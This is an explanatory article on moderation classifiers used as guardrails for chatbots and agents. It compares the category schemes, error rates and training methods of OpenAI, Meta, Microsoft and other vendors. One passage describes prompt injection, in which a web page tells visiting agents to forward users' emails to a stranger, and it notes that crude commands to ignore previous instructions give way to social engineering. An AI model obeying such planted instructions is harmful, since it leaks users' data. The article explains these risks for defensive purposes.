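# Moderation classifiers as guardrails: false positives, category design and the limits of flagging by text alone

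## What a moderation classifier returns

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content, usually text and sometimes images, as harmful or benign. Most classifiers also identify the kind of harm, such as violence or harassment, and score each kind. Websites first used them to sort comments and posts. Developers now also use them with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to screen what users type and what the model writes back.

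A moderation classifier can serve as a guardrail, a check outside the main model that can block, reroute or report the model's inputs, outputs or actions. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the classifier decides whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks, but doesn't chat or complete tasks.

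OpenAI offers a free moderation classifier through its moderation endpoint, a web address where a developer's program sends content and receives a structured verdict. The underlying model, omni-moderation-latest, accepts text and images but not audio. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model's main purpose is to help developers protect their users and applications from harm. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends the endpoint, but adds that developers may prefer to build their own filter.

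### One frame from a war film

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the endpoint, includes a complete response for a single frame of a war film. The first field that matters is `flagged`, which is true. This is the yes-or-no verdict on the image as a whole, and according to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference, it is true whenever any one category is. The `categories` field then gives a separate true or false for each of thirteen harm categories. Only violence is true here. The `category_scores` field gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and `category_applied_input_types` lists whether each score applies to text, to an image or to both. A selection from the response:

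| Category | Flag | Score | Input the score applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | true | 0.860 | image |
| violence/graphic | false | 0.377 | image |
| harassment/threatening | false | 0.002 | none |
| self-harm | false | 0.001 | image |
| hate | false | 0.0000003 | none |
| sexual | false | 0.0000002 | image |

The "none" entries appear because some categories work on text only, and this request contained no text. OpenAI states that such categories score 0 when a developer sends only an image. In its own example, however, their scores are tiny but not zero, and threatening harassment scores slightly higher than self-harm, a category that does support images. Developers should therefore check the list of input types, rather than look for an exact zero, to tell whether a score is meaningful.

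The flag is correct by OpenAI's definition, since the violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and a battle scene plausibly does. But a site that hosts film reviews would have no reason to remove the picture. The response has no field for whether the image is fiction or news, or for what the uploader meant by it, so the developer has to supply that context.

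OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the content falls in the category, so 0.860 doesn't measure how violent the image is. A clearly visible shove could in principle score higher than a massacre obscured by fog. OpenAI also doesn't promise that 86 out of every 100 images with this score are violent.

The classifier sets the flag by applying a threshold to the score. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), who used the endpoint to score model responses in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, note that OpenAI keeps this threshold internal. The war film example gives only loose bounds. If OpenAI applies a simple cut-off to each category, the one for violence is at or below 0.860 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.377. The two cut-offs could be the same or quite different.

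Developers can also ignore the flag and apply their own cut-off to the scores. An app for small children might act on graphic violence scores of 0.3 or higher, which would catch this frame, while an archive of war photography might switch off the violence categories altogether. Developers need to check these cut-offs from time to time, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating.

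Sometimes a researcher wants one number per item instead of thirteen. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, a paper from Meta that introduced a guardrail classifier built on a language model, took the highest category score when they compared services of this kind:

ŷ = max(ŷ₁, ŷ₂, …, ŷₙ)

where ŷ₁ to ŷₙ are the scores for the n harm categories. For the war film that gives 0.860. The result is handy for ranking items, but it can part ways with the flag. If the thresholds differ between categories, an item with a top score of 0.5 in one category might carry a flag while an item with 0.6 in another does not.

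### Before the model, after it, or both

A developer can run the classifier on the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, on the model's output before it reaches the user, or both. According to Artificial Analysis, input checks can stop attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the model's safety training) and attempts to extract personal data without the cost of running the main model, while output checks catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

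Inan and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo. Their classifier should label the question safe and the answer unsafe, under the category of criminal planning. Checking only the question, however carefully, would not have caught the unsafe answer.

Input and output checks also differ in how long they make the user wait. An input check can run while the main model works, so it need not add a noticeable delay. An output check may have to hold the text back until the check has finished.

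Since 4 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have been able to get separate moderation results for the input and the output without a separate request. They add a `moderation` setting to an ordinary request for text, and the response contains both results along with the generated text. The results do not block the text. "The model still generates normally," OpenAI writes, and it leaves developers to review the results before showing the text to anyone or acting on it.

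The timing matters most for applications that stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. The scores arrive only once the output is complete, so a user can read an entire harmful answer before it is scored. The developer can prevent this by holding the text back, but then loses the speed of streaming.

In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the option returns a score but does not stop a bad input from running. A respondent, apparently from OpenAI staff, confirmed this and recommended the standalone endpoint for screening input before generation. Another participant liked the option for chained operations, where one step's output becomes the next step's input, because the included score saves a call to the endpoint.

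A moderation step can fail and return an error message instead of scores. Someone has to decide whether unchecked text then goes through or waits. If the code treats a missing flag as "false", the text goes through by accident.

OpenAI advises against automatically blocking everything that is flagged. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, to use the flag for a first pass, and to use the categories and scores for logging, routing, audit trails and human review. OpenAI repeats this advice in a newer copy of the guide, whose code samples call GPT-6.2 Astra. One reason for it is that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. This might happen with the guide's sample prompt, which mentions a user who wants instructions for a harmful weapon and asks the model to draft a brief refusal and suggest something safer. An application that blocks every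 flagged output could then discard both the refusal and the safer suggestion, even though the model did what the developer wanted.

### Counting the mistakes

Flags on harmless content are the main drawback of these systems, and the different ways of counting them are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 prompts, of which 70 are harmful. That is about the share Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *ToxicChat* for a sample of real prompts to a public chatbot. The counts below are invented.

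| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Benign prompts | 28 | 902 | 930 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The 28 benign prompts that the classifier flags are its false positives. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the classifier flags, here 28 out of 930, or about 3%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 56 out of 70, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 56 out of 84, or about 67%.

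So the same classifier has a false positive rate of 3%, but one in three of its flags is wrong. The two figures differ because benign prompts far outnumber harmful ones, and the gap widens as harmful prompts get rarer. Accuracy is even less useful as a measure, because this classifier gets 958 out of 1,000 prompts right and one that never flagged anything would still get 930 right.

Published comparisons often report two other measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.73 in this example), and it falls sharply if either is poor. Specificity is the share of benign content that the classifier does not flag, or 1 minus the false positive rate. Artificial Analysis reports both, and uses "over-refusal" to mean a classifier blocking safe content. That term is better reserved for a language model refusing a harmless request, since the two errors come from different systems and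 have different remedies.

### From posts to prompts

The older classifiers worked on online comments. The best known is Perspective, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Hartmann (2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields, including the evaluation of language models, but complains that its model changed periodically without version numbers or disclosure. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

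Scoring a prompt is a different task from scoring a comment, even when the words are identical. A post does harm when people read it, so a moderator judges it by what it shows them, such as an insult, a threat or a gory picture. A prompt may have no reader except the model, so its potential for harm depends on what the answer would enable. "How to shoplift", which OpenAI gives as an example for its illicit category, would hurt nobody as a line on a forum, but as a prompt it asks for a method. Conversely, a prompt that quotes an abusive message and asks for help reporting it is harmless.

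To measure how badly the comment tools coped with the change, Lin and colleagues collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. They labelled the prompts for toxicity with some help from existing tools. OpenAI's endpoint at the time had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, while Perspective, at its recommended threshold, had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. Both services were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but they missed more than 88% of the toxic ones. HateBERT, a research model for abusive language, caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

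A second experiment suggests that the training data is the cause. The researchers trained one version of the same small language model on six older datasets combined and another on their own chatbot prompts. The first version scored an F1 of 42.7 out of 100 and the second 72.1. Part of that gap exists because the test prompts came from the same demo and the same annotators as the second training set, but it seems too large for that to be the only reason. The figures for the commercial services are for the tools as they were in 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced its model.

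The chatbot's reply didn't help much in detecting toxic prompts. A classifier given only the reply detected 58.7% of them, compared with 68.7% for one given only the prompt, and using both brought no significant gain. Together with the tiger example, this suggests that prompts and replies are poor substitutes for each other.

Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, which they believed nobody had done before. They objected that none of the existing services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, distinguished the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the AI, although users mostly ask for information and the AI mostly provides it. They also objected that each service enforced one fixed policy, that outsiders could not retrain it, and that the underlying models were small. Llama Guard uses the same model for both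 tasks and changes only the wording of the instruction.

A classifier specialised for chatbots may not moderate a forum well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that, in tests on posts from the social network Bluesky, a version of Llama Guard often missed rude and graphic material, including targeted insults, even when given the platform's own definitions. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, correctly applied those definitions to the insults and profanities that Llama Guard missed.

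What an answer would enable matters more when the model can act on the answer itself. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. To use a tool, it issues a tool call, an instruction that names the tool and supplies the details, such as "send email" with an address and a text. OpenAI's endpoint covers only some parts of such an exchange.

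Agents also read a great deal that their users did not write, which exposes them to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a third party misleading the model by slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. For example, a web page might contain instructions for visiting agents to forward their users' latest emails to a stranger, and an agent that falls for it obeys as though its user had asked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or getting people to do things under a false pretext, more than crude commands to ignore previous instructions.

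## Choosing and defining the categories

Before screening posts, prompts or the emails an agent reads, a developer needs a list of harms to look for. A taxonomy is such a list with definitions and boundaries. Defining even one category takes some work. A team that wants a category for instructions that help people commit crimes has to decide what counts as help, whether to include fiction, and how to handle text that also fits a neighbouring category. It also has to collect examples and think of exceptions, such as a course for trainee locksmiths.

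If the team forgets about locksmiths when it defines the category, annotators who follow the definition will label lockpicking lessons harmful, and the classifier will learn to flag them. Locksmiths will see those flags as mistakes, but testing won't count them as false positives because the test labels follow the same definition.

Trial labelling helps to find such gaps. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), one researcher labelled 520 model responses as a pilot, used that experience to write a definition of harm, and finalised it before labelling another 1,040. The definition sets a lower threshold for harm when the request is more serious. A response about weapons or hacking counts as harmful if it agrees to help and offers steps, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. Fake news, defamation and insults count only if they could plausibly cause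 harm, so an obvious joke doesn't.

Most researchers borrow an existing taxonomy. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and found that 53 reused a taxonomy, 19 used none and only 4 proposed their own. So the choices behind a few popular taxonomies, and any oddities in them, spread widely.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI defines each category of its moderation endpoint in a sentence or two. In condensed form:

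| Category | Content it covers | Images? |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | no |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | no |
| hate | Hate based on a listed characteristic, such as race or religion | no |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm to the group | no |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | no |
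| illicit/violent | The same, with a reference to violence or getting a weapon | no |
| self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | yes |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or instructions to self-harm | yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | yes |
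| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | no |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury | yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | yes |

Seven of the thirteen categories don't apply to images. A racist cartoon sent without text gets no usable hate score. The category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so a site that accepts pictures needs another tool to detect sexual images of children.

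The boundary between hate and harassment depends on the target. Hate has to be based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Contempt for any other group is harassment, and OpenAI's example of such a group is chess players. Age isn't on the list either, so under the definition as written, a rant against old people is also harassment. An app that blocks both categories can ignore the distinction, but a platform that suspends users for hate and only warns them for harassment will apply the wrong penalty if it confuses the two.

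The definition of the illicit category covers content that gives advice on committing illicit acts, but its example, "how to shoplift", reads more like a request for advice, so developers have to infer that requests count too. The violent version needs only a reference to violence or to procuring a weapon, so a question about stealing a hunting rifle fits even if nobody gets hurt. Read literally, the definition also covers a question about shoplifting from a supermarket where a man was stabbed last week. A question about buying a rifle legally fits neither category, although it shares most of its words with a question about stealing one.

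The three self-harm labels are useful because they call for different responses. The intent label covers messages like "I'm going to cut myself tonight", whose writer may need help quickly. The instructions label is more useful on the model's output, where the right response is usually to block the text. "I cut myself when I was fifteen" describes neither a present act nor a plan, so it fits the general label at most. The labels overlap, since the general and instructions labels both cover encouragement.

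Sexual content is the only family with a stated exclusion. OpenAI defines it as content meant to arouse and leaves out sex education and wellness. A question about which contraceptives are safe during breastfeeding should therefore pass, although it is about sex. The violence category, by contrast, covers any depiction of death or injury, so a first-aid manual and a history of the Somme both fit the definition.

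*GLiGuard*, a paper on Fastino Labs' small guardrail classifier of the same name, shows the effect of such a definition. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined some of the harmful items that the classifier had missed in OpenAI's public moderation test set, and all of these were first-person stories of injury or self-harm. In one, a person landed badly after flipping over the handlebars of a bike. The "harmful" label on that story is correct if any depiction of physical injury counts, but hardly any website would want to block it.

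### Llama Guard and Azure

Llama Guard 4, Meta's current guardrail classifier, takes most of its categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. The last category covers abuses such as denial-of-service attacks. According to NVIDIA, which hosts the model, Meta added it to the MLCommons list for uses that involve tools.

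MLCommons has changed its list of hazard categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* had 13, while *AILuminate*, the paper on version 1.0, has 12 and puts elections under specialized advice. Llama Guard keeps elections separate, so two products described as following the MLCommons taxonomy may differ.

Meta writes its definitions as rules about what AI models should not create. Several, including those for violent crimes and self-harm, depend on whether the content "enables, encourages, or excuses" the act. A novelist's battle scene does none of these, so it should pass, whereas OpenAI's violence category would cover it. Llama Guard has no harassment category, which may partly explain why a version of it missed insults in the Bluesky test.

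The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of the violated categories if the verdict is "unsafe". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the previous version, explains that its score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. This gives one score for the whole verdict, whereas OpenAI's endpoint returns thirteen scores.

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial service, uses only four harm categories (hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm) and rates the severity of content in each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft's *Public Preview*, an early announcement of the service, numbers these levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. According to Microsoft, the default filter for text models that customers deploy from its catalogue acts on content rated medium or above.

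Microsoft's categories are very broad. Violence, for instance, includes language that describes weapons, so the severity level has to separate harmful text from harmless text. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of safe text in the violence category. But some of the levels overlap. The safe level of violence covers terms used in education and history, while the medium level covers historical references to the Holocaust, even without endorsement or glorification. A pupil's question about Treblinka fits both descriptions, and the default filter allows it if it is rated safe but blocks it if it is rated medium.

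Microsoft's description of the threshold settings is confusing too. It calls "Low" the least restrictive setting, though it flags everything from low severity up, and "High" the most restrictive, though it flags only the most severe content. Going by the behaviour it describes, "Low" is the most restrictive and "High" the least. A school that picked "High" as a precaution would get the weakest filter.

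### Four borderline prompts

The labels below come from reading the published definitions, and the classifiers themselves might well return something else.

| Prompt | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard 4 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chess players are vermin." | harassment | safe | hate and fairness, medium |
| "I run a corner shop. How do shoplifters get past security tags?" | illicit, or no flag | non-violent crimes, or safe | safe |
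| "I used to cut myself. How do I explain the scars to my daughter?" | self-harm, or no flag | safe | self-harm, low or medium |
| "How much ibuprofen can I give a child who weighs 20 kilos?" | no flag | specialized advice | safe |

Three schemes treat hatred of chess players differently because each has its own definition of hate. Microsoft includes harassment and bullying under hate, and rates dehumanizing language about any group as medium severity. Meta limits hate to protected characteristics and has no other category that covers the insult.

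The shopkeeper's question is harder because an honest answer explains how to defeat a security tag, whether the reader is a shopkeeper or a thief. The user states a purpose, but anyone can claim the same one. Azure avoids the problem only because none of its four harm categories covers non-violent crime, so it would also pass the plain request "how to shoplift".

The scars again fit two of Microsoft's severity levels. Its definitions list personal experiences related to self-harm at low and personal experiences about self-harm or suicide at medium. The default filter would block this parent's message at medium but not at low.

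Llama Guard's category for the ibuprofen question covers specialized medical advice whether or not it is correct. That might suit a bank's chatbot, but it would make a pharmacy's chatbot useless. OpenAI's endpoint and Azure have no category that would catch a dangerously wrong dose in the reply.

### Topic or purpose

A definition by topic, like Microsoft's "language related to" various things, covers benign questions as well as harmful ones. Meta instead defines harm by purpose or effect, which excludes the work of historians and novelists who write about the same topics. That is a reason to define harm by purpose, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

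A classifier trained on labelled examples learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the benign ones, rather than applying the definition directly. If most of the training texts that mention guns are harmful, the word "gun" becomes good evidence of harm, even if the definition depends on purpose.

GLiGuard's violence category, for example, covers content that promotes, glorifies or gives instructions for violence, but the classifier flagged the question "Like a gun?", which does none of these. It also flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and a question about asking someone out on a date as sexual content. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute errors like these to surface cues, such as the word "charge", which the classifier treats as harmful regardless of context. A purpose-based definition therefore needs benign training examples that use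 the same words as the harmful ones.

Some messages are too short to show whether the request is harmful. One test set that Zaratiana and colleagues used labels "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe, but they think GLiGuard was right to flag it. However, a parent who has just found an empty pill bottle could ask the same question. The taxonomy's designers can specify whether flagging a harmless question is worse than missing a harmful one, but they can't make those six words show who is asking.

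Topic categories also have advantages. Annotators will probably agree more often on whether a message is about self-harm than on why somebody wrote it. A topic classifier also makes a good first stage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a slower model review it against a detailed taxonomy. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra computing time, but the user may never notice.

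### How many labels, and how fine

A text can be harmful in two ways at once, such as a message that threatens a religious group with a bomb. A classifier that must pick one category will misfile it half the time. It may also miss it completely, for a mathematical reason. A single-label classifier usually turns its raw scores s₁ to sₙ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

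These probabilities always add up to 1, so the categories compete. A multi-label classifier uses the sigmoid function on each score separately:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ))

Suppose the bomb threat has raw scores of 2 for hate, 2 for violence and −3 for self-harm (invented numbers). Softmax converts the hate and violence scores to 0.498 each, so neither category is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The sigmoid converts them to 0.88 each, so both are flagged.

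GLiGuard uses softmax for its overall safe-or-unsafe verdict and a sigmoid for its 14 harm categories, which lets it assign several categories to the same text. But Zaratiana and colleagues had a language model assign one harm category to each harmful training text, so the training examples show little of this overlap.

Every extra category is also another chance to be wrong, since any one of them can set the overall flag. If each of OpenAI's thirteen categories wrongly flagged half a percent of benign texts, and the errors were independent, the share of benign texts with at least one flag would be

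1 − 0.995¹³ ≈ 6.3%.

In practice the errors probably cluster on the same texts, which would lower the figure, but it can't fall below the rate of the worst single category. GLiGuard's results show the same effect. When its verdict came from the safe-or-unsafe output alone, it had an F1 of 95.8 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 73.0 on OpenAI's moderation set. When a flag in any harm category could also make the verdict "unsafe", the HarmBench score rose to 99.0 and the OpenAI score fell to 69.0. Adding a check for jailbreak strategies lowered the OpenAI score to 66.9. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the drops to false positives on ambiguous prompts.

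Narrower categories are also harder to classify accurately. OpenAI reports that in its own text-only test, every subcategory had a lower AUPRC than its parent. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Harassment scored 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637, while self-harm scored 0.841 and self-harm instructions 0.673. Rarity may explain some of the gap, because AUPRC tends to be lower when a test set contains fewer harmful items.

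Still, narrow categories give developers more control than broad ones. A boxing magazine can switch off OpenAI's violence category and leave the category for threatening harassment on. Azure puts both threats and fight reports under violence, so the magazine can only raise the severity threshold, which works only if threats score as more severe than fight reports.

Grading severity, which is different from scoring confidence, leaves the final decision to the developer, who must still choose which grades count as harmful. Wan and colleagues used one automatic judge that rated harm from 1 to 5. The share of responses counted as harmful was 4.6% when the cutoff was 3 or above and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

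A scale with more levels also has more boundaries to define, as the question about Treblinka illustrates. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese developer Qwen, has three classes, safe, controversial and unsafe, with the middle one for content that depends on the policy. The guidelines in MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* use only two, classing a model's response as either violating or non-violating. Two classes are reasonable for a benchmark, which has to produce a result, but a company with human reviewers will probably find a third class more useful.

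### Harms without a category

Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 responses that two open models gave to harmful requests. The annotator judged 48 of them harmful. ToxiGuardrail, a classifier for toxic language, flagged 3 of the 1,040 and none of the 48. Toxic language was the wrong category for detecting the harmful responses, because most of them gave instructions without any toxic wording. Wan and colleagues left the classifier out of their main comparison.

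OpenAI's endpoint does have categories for instructions, and it did better, though still not well. In May 2026 it caught 13 of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 45 others that the annotator considered harmless. Of the 35 harmful responses it missed, 23 (about two thirds) answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news, which OpenAI has no category for. The missing category doesn't explain the other 12 misses. Even if none of the 13 responses it caught involved misinformation, its recall on harmful responses outside that category would be 13 out of 25, or 52%.

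At least 32 of the 45 false positives were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and the endpoint received only the response. OpenAI warns developers that refusals may be flagged. In the same comparison, Llama Guard 3, which received both the request and the response, missed 3 of the 48 and flagged 20 others. All of these figures rest on one person's labels and on English requests from a single dataset. Another annotator would have labeled some responses differently, but that seems unlikely to close the gap between the endpoint's 35 misses and Llama Guard 3's 3.

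A misinformation category is hard to apply, partly because falsehood often isn't visible in the text. Wan and colleagues note that their annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. A classifier that can't look anything up has the same limitation. Llama Guard's categories for defamation and elections already depend on whether a statement is false, so the classifier has to guess from the statement's plausibility and what it learned in training. A developer may reasonably leave misinformation out rather than add a category that doesn't work.

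Gaps are widest in specialist fields. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, from bar association rules to company codes of conduct, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They had language models write texts that break each rule, along with benign texts on the same subject, and ran 19 guardrails on the result. Recall, in percent, for three of them:

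| Domain | OpenAI endpoint | Azure | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and posting platforms | 14.7 | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.9 | 1.8 | 75.9 |
| Finance | 9.1 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Law | 4.8 | 0.3 | 65.8 |
| Code generation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 29.0 |
| EU AI Act | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Azure's results in finance and law fit its category list, which covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm but not insider trading or forged evidence. Llama Guard has categories for non-violent crimes and specialized advice, which can apply to such content. But missing categories can't explain all the results, because all three schemes have categories suited to messaging platforms, and the OpenAI endpoint and Azure still caught less than 15% of the violations there. Machine-written examples may also differ from what people post.

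The three schemes also have no harm category that directly covers an agent taking an action the user never authorized, though Microsoft lists a separate "task adherence" check for agents.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Filling a gap in a conventional classifier means collecting new examples and retraining it because, as OpenAI points out, the classifier is never given the policy itself.

The alternative is to supply the policy at run time, with the text. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes with freely downloadable weights. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site could write one against fake reviews, without training a model. Google's ShieldGemma also judges content against a policy in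 its prompt, but outputs only yes or no. GLiGuard takes the names and descriptions of its labels as part of its input. It was trained with the labels shuffled and about one in seven removed at random, so that developers can later request only the labels they need.

It is harder to establish whether these classifiers follow a new policy. The most direct test would hold the texts fixed, change one clause of the policy, and check that the verdicts change where they should and nowhere else. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a somewhat different test, in which the model was given several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if the verdicts under all of them were right. The larger version of the model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the larger of the general-purpose models they derive from. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode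 scored 43.2%.

The 46.3% score counts a result as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so its accuracy on each policy could be much higher. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. The result suggests that the extra training improved the model's ability to apply written policies, but it doesn't show what happens when somebody edits one.

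The question is still open for GLiGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues show that it works with subsets and combinations of the labels it was trained on, and leave performance under other moderation schemes to future work. ShieldGemma did badly on the domain rules in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, where the 9-billion-parameter version caught 1.0% of violations in finance and 1.5% in law. But that benchmark measures how well a guardrail covers many rules, and doesn't compare verdicts before and after a change.

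Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt, but a new description may not fully override the definition the classifier learned in training. When Wan and colleagues left the category list out of their prompt, Llama Guard 3 still caught 45 of the 48 harmful responses, apparently by applying a notion of harm from its training. The Bluesky result also suggests this, since a general-purpose model applied the platform's definitions where the specialized classifier did not.

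Policy readers also take more computing power to run. OpenAI says safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some of its launches. It also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning that comes with a verdict isn't a reliable record of how the model applied the policy, because OpenAI warns that it can include rules the policy doesn't contain. A developer who changes a clause can check the effect more reliably by rerunning a few hundred texts from near the old boundary and comparing the verdicts.

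## Training data, labels and types of model

Most moderation classifiers still learn their categories from labelled examples. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how OpenAI collected such examples for an early version of its moderation endpoint. The developer document that OpenAI published in June 2026 outlines the same process for the current model and refers readers to the 2022 paper for the details. The process is a loop:

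1. OpenAI draws a large random sample of real traffic and masks personal information.
2. The latest version of the classifier scores every text in the sample.
3. A selection procedure uses the scores to pick the texts most worth labelling.
4. Annotators label those texts, and auditors check some of the labels.
5. OpenAI adds the labelled texts to the training set, along with synthetic examples for categories that are short of data, then retrains the classifier and starts again.

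### Finding rare examples

Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. To find 1,000 hateful threats at that rate, a team would have to label almost six million randomly chosen prompts.

Active learning reduces labelling work by using the current model's scores to help choose which texts people label. OpenAI's procedure draws on three pools: texts chosen at random, texts that score above a threshold in some category, and texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. High-scoring texts supply harmful examples and also expose false positives when annotators find nothing wrong with them. The random pool keeps some of the data representative of real traffic. It also offers the best chance of finding harmful texts with very low scores, which the other two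 pools would exclude.

To test the procedure, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of selection, labelling and retraining. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. They then repeated the experiment with random selection. The last two columns of the table below apply the published percentages to a batch of 2,000.

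| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Random, per 2,000 | Active, per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | fewer than 1 | 13 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |

About 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the classifier trained on them improved more in every category. But each batch still contained only 13 hateful threats.

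Selecting examples this way also changes their mix, which can change the classifier's verdicts. Qwen (2025) found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made its classifier more permissive, changing its verdict on some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. A training set that is 40% harmful could make a classifier stricter.

Public datasets cost less than labelled production traffic but were a poor substitute for it. Their texts are usually short and often come from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's production texts were much longer. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621.

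Unlabelled production texts can make up part of the difference. Markov and colleagues added a second network, called a critic, that tries to tell public texts from production texts by looking at the classifier's internal representation of them. The classifier then minimises

L = L_c + λ · L_d

where L_c is its ordinary classification error, L_d measures how well the critic separates the two sources, and λ is a small weight (0.01 in the paper). This pushes the classifier towards features that work on both kinds of text. It raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 without a single production label. Once the labelled production texts were available, though, it added almost nothing (0.632 against 0.621).

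### When annotators disagree

Without precise instructions, annotators rely on their own judgment and label similar texts differently. OpenAI's team held regular sessions to review borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. For each category, auditors also relabelled 10 texts that annotators had labelled harmful and 10 that the model scored above 0.5, because a random sample would have contained too few harmful texts to be useful. The auditors then used their own labels as the truth to calculate the annotators' F1 score.

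The classifier can also help find labelling mistakes. Markov and colleagues split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. They audited some of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every text in the disputed group.

These checks make the labels more consistent, but people still disagree about what is hateful. Markov and colleagues cite research in which the researchers, amateur annotators and expert annotators agreed on hate speech only 14% of the time. When an auditor and an annotator disagree, the auditor's judgement decides the label.

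Disagreement also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain post harmful and 40% would not. Whichever verdict the model gives, it can't agree with a randomly chosen annotator more than 60% of the time. If a tenth of a test set consists of posts like this and everybody agrees on the rest, the highest accuracy any model can expect against one annotator's labels is

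0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%.

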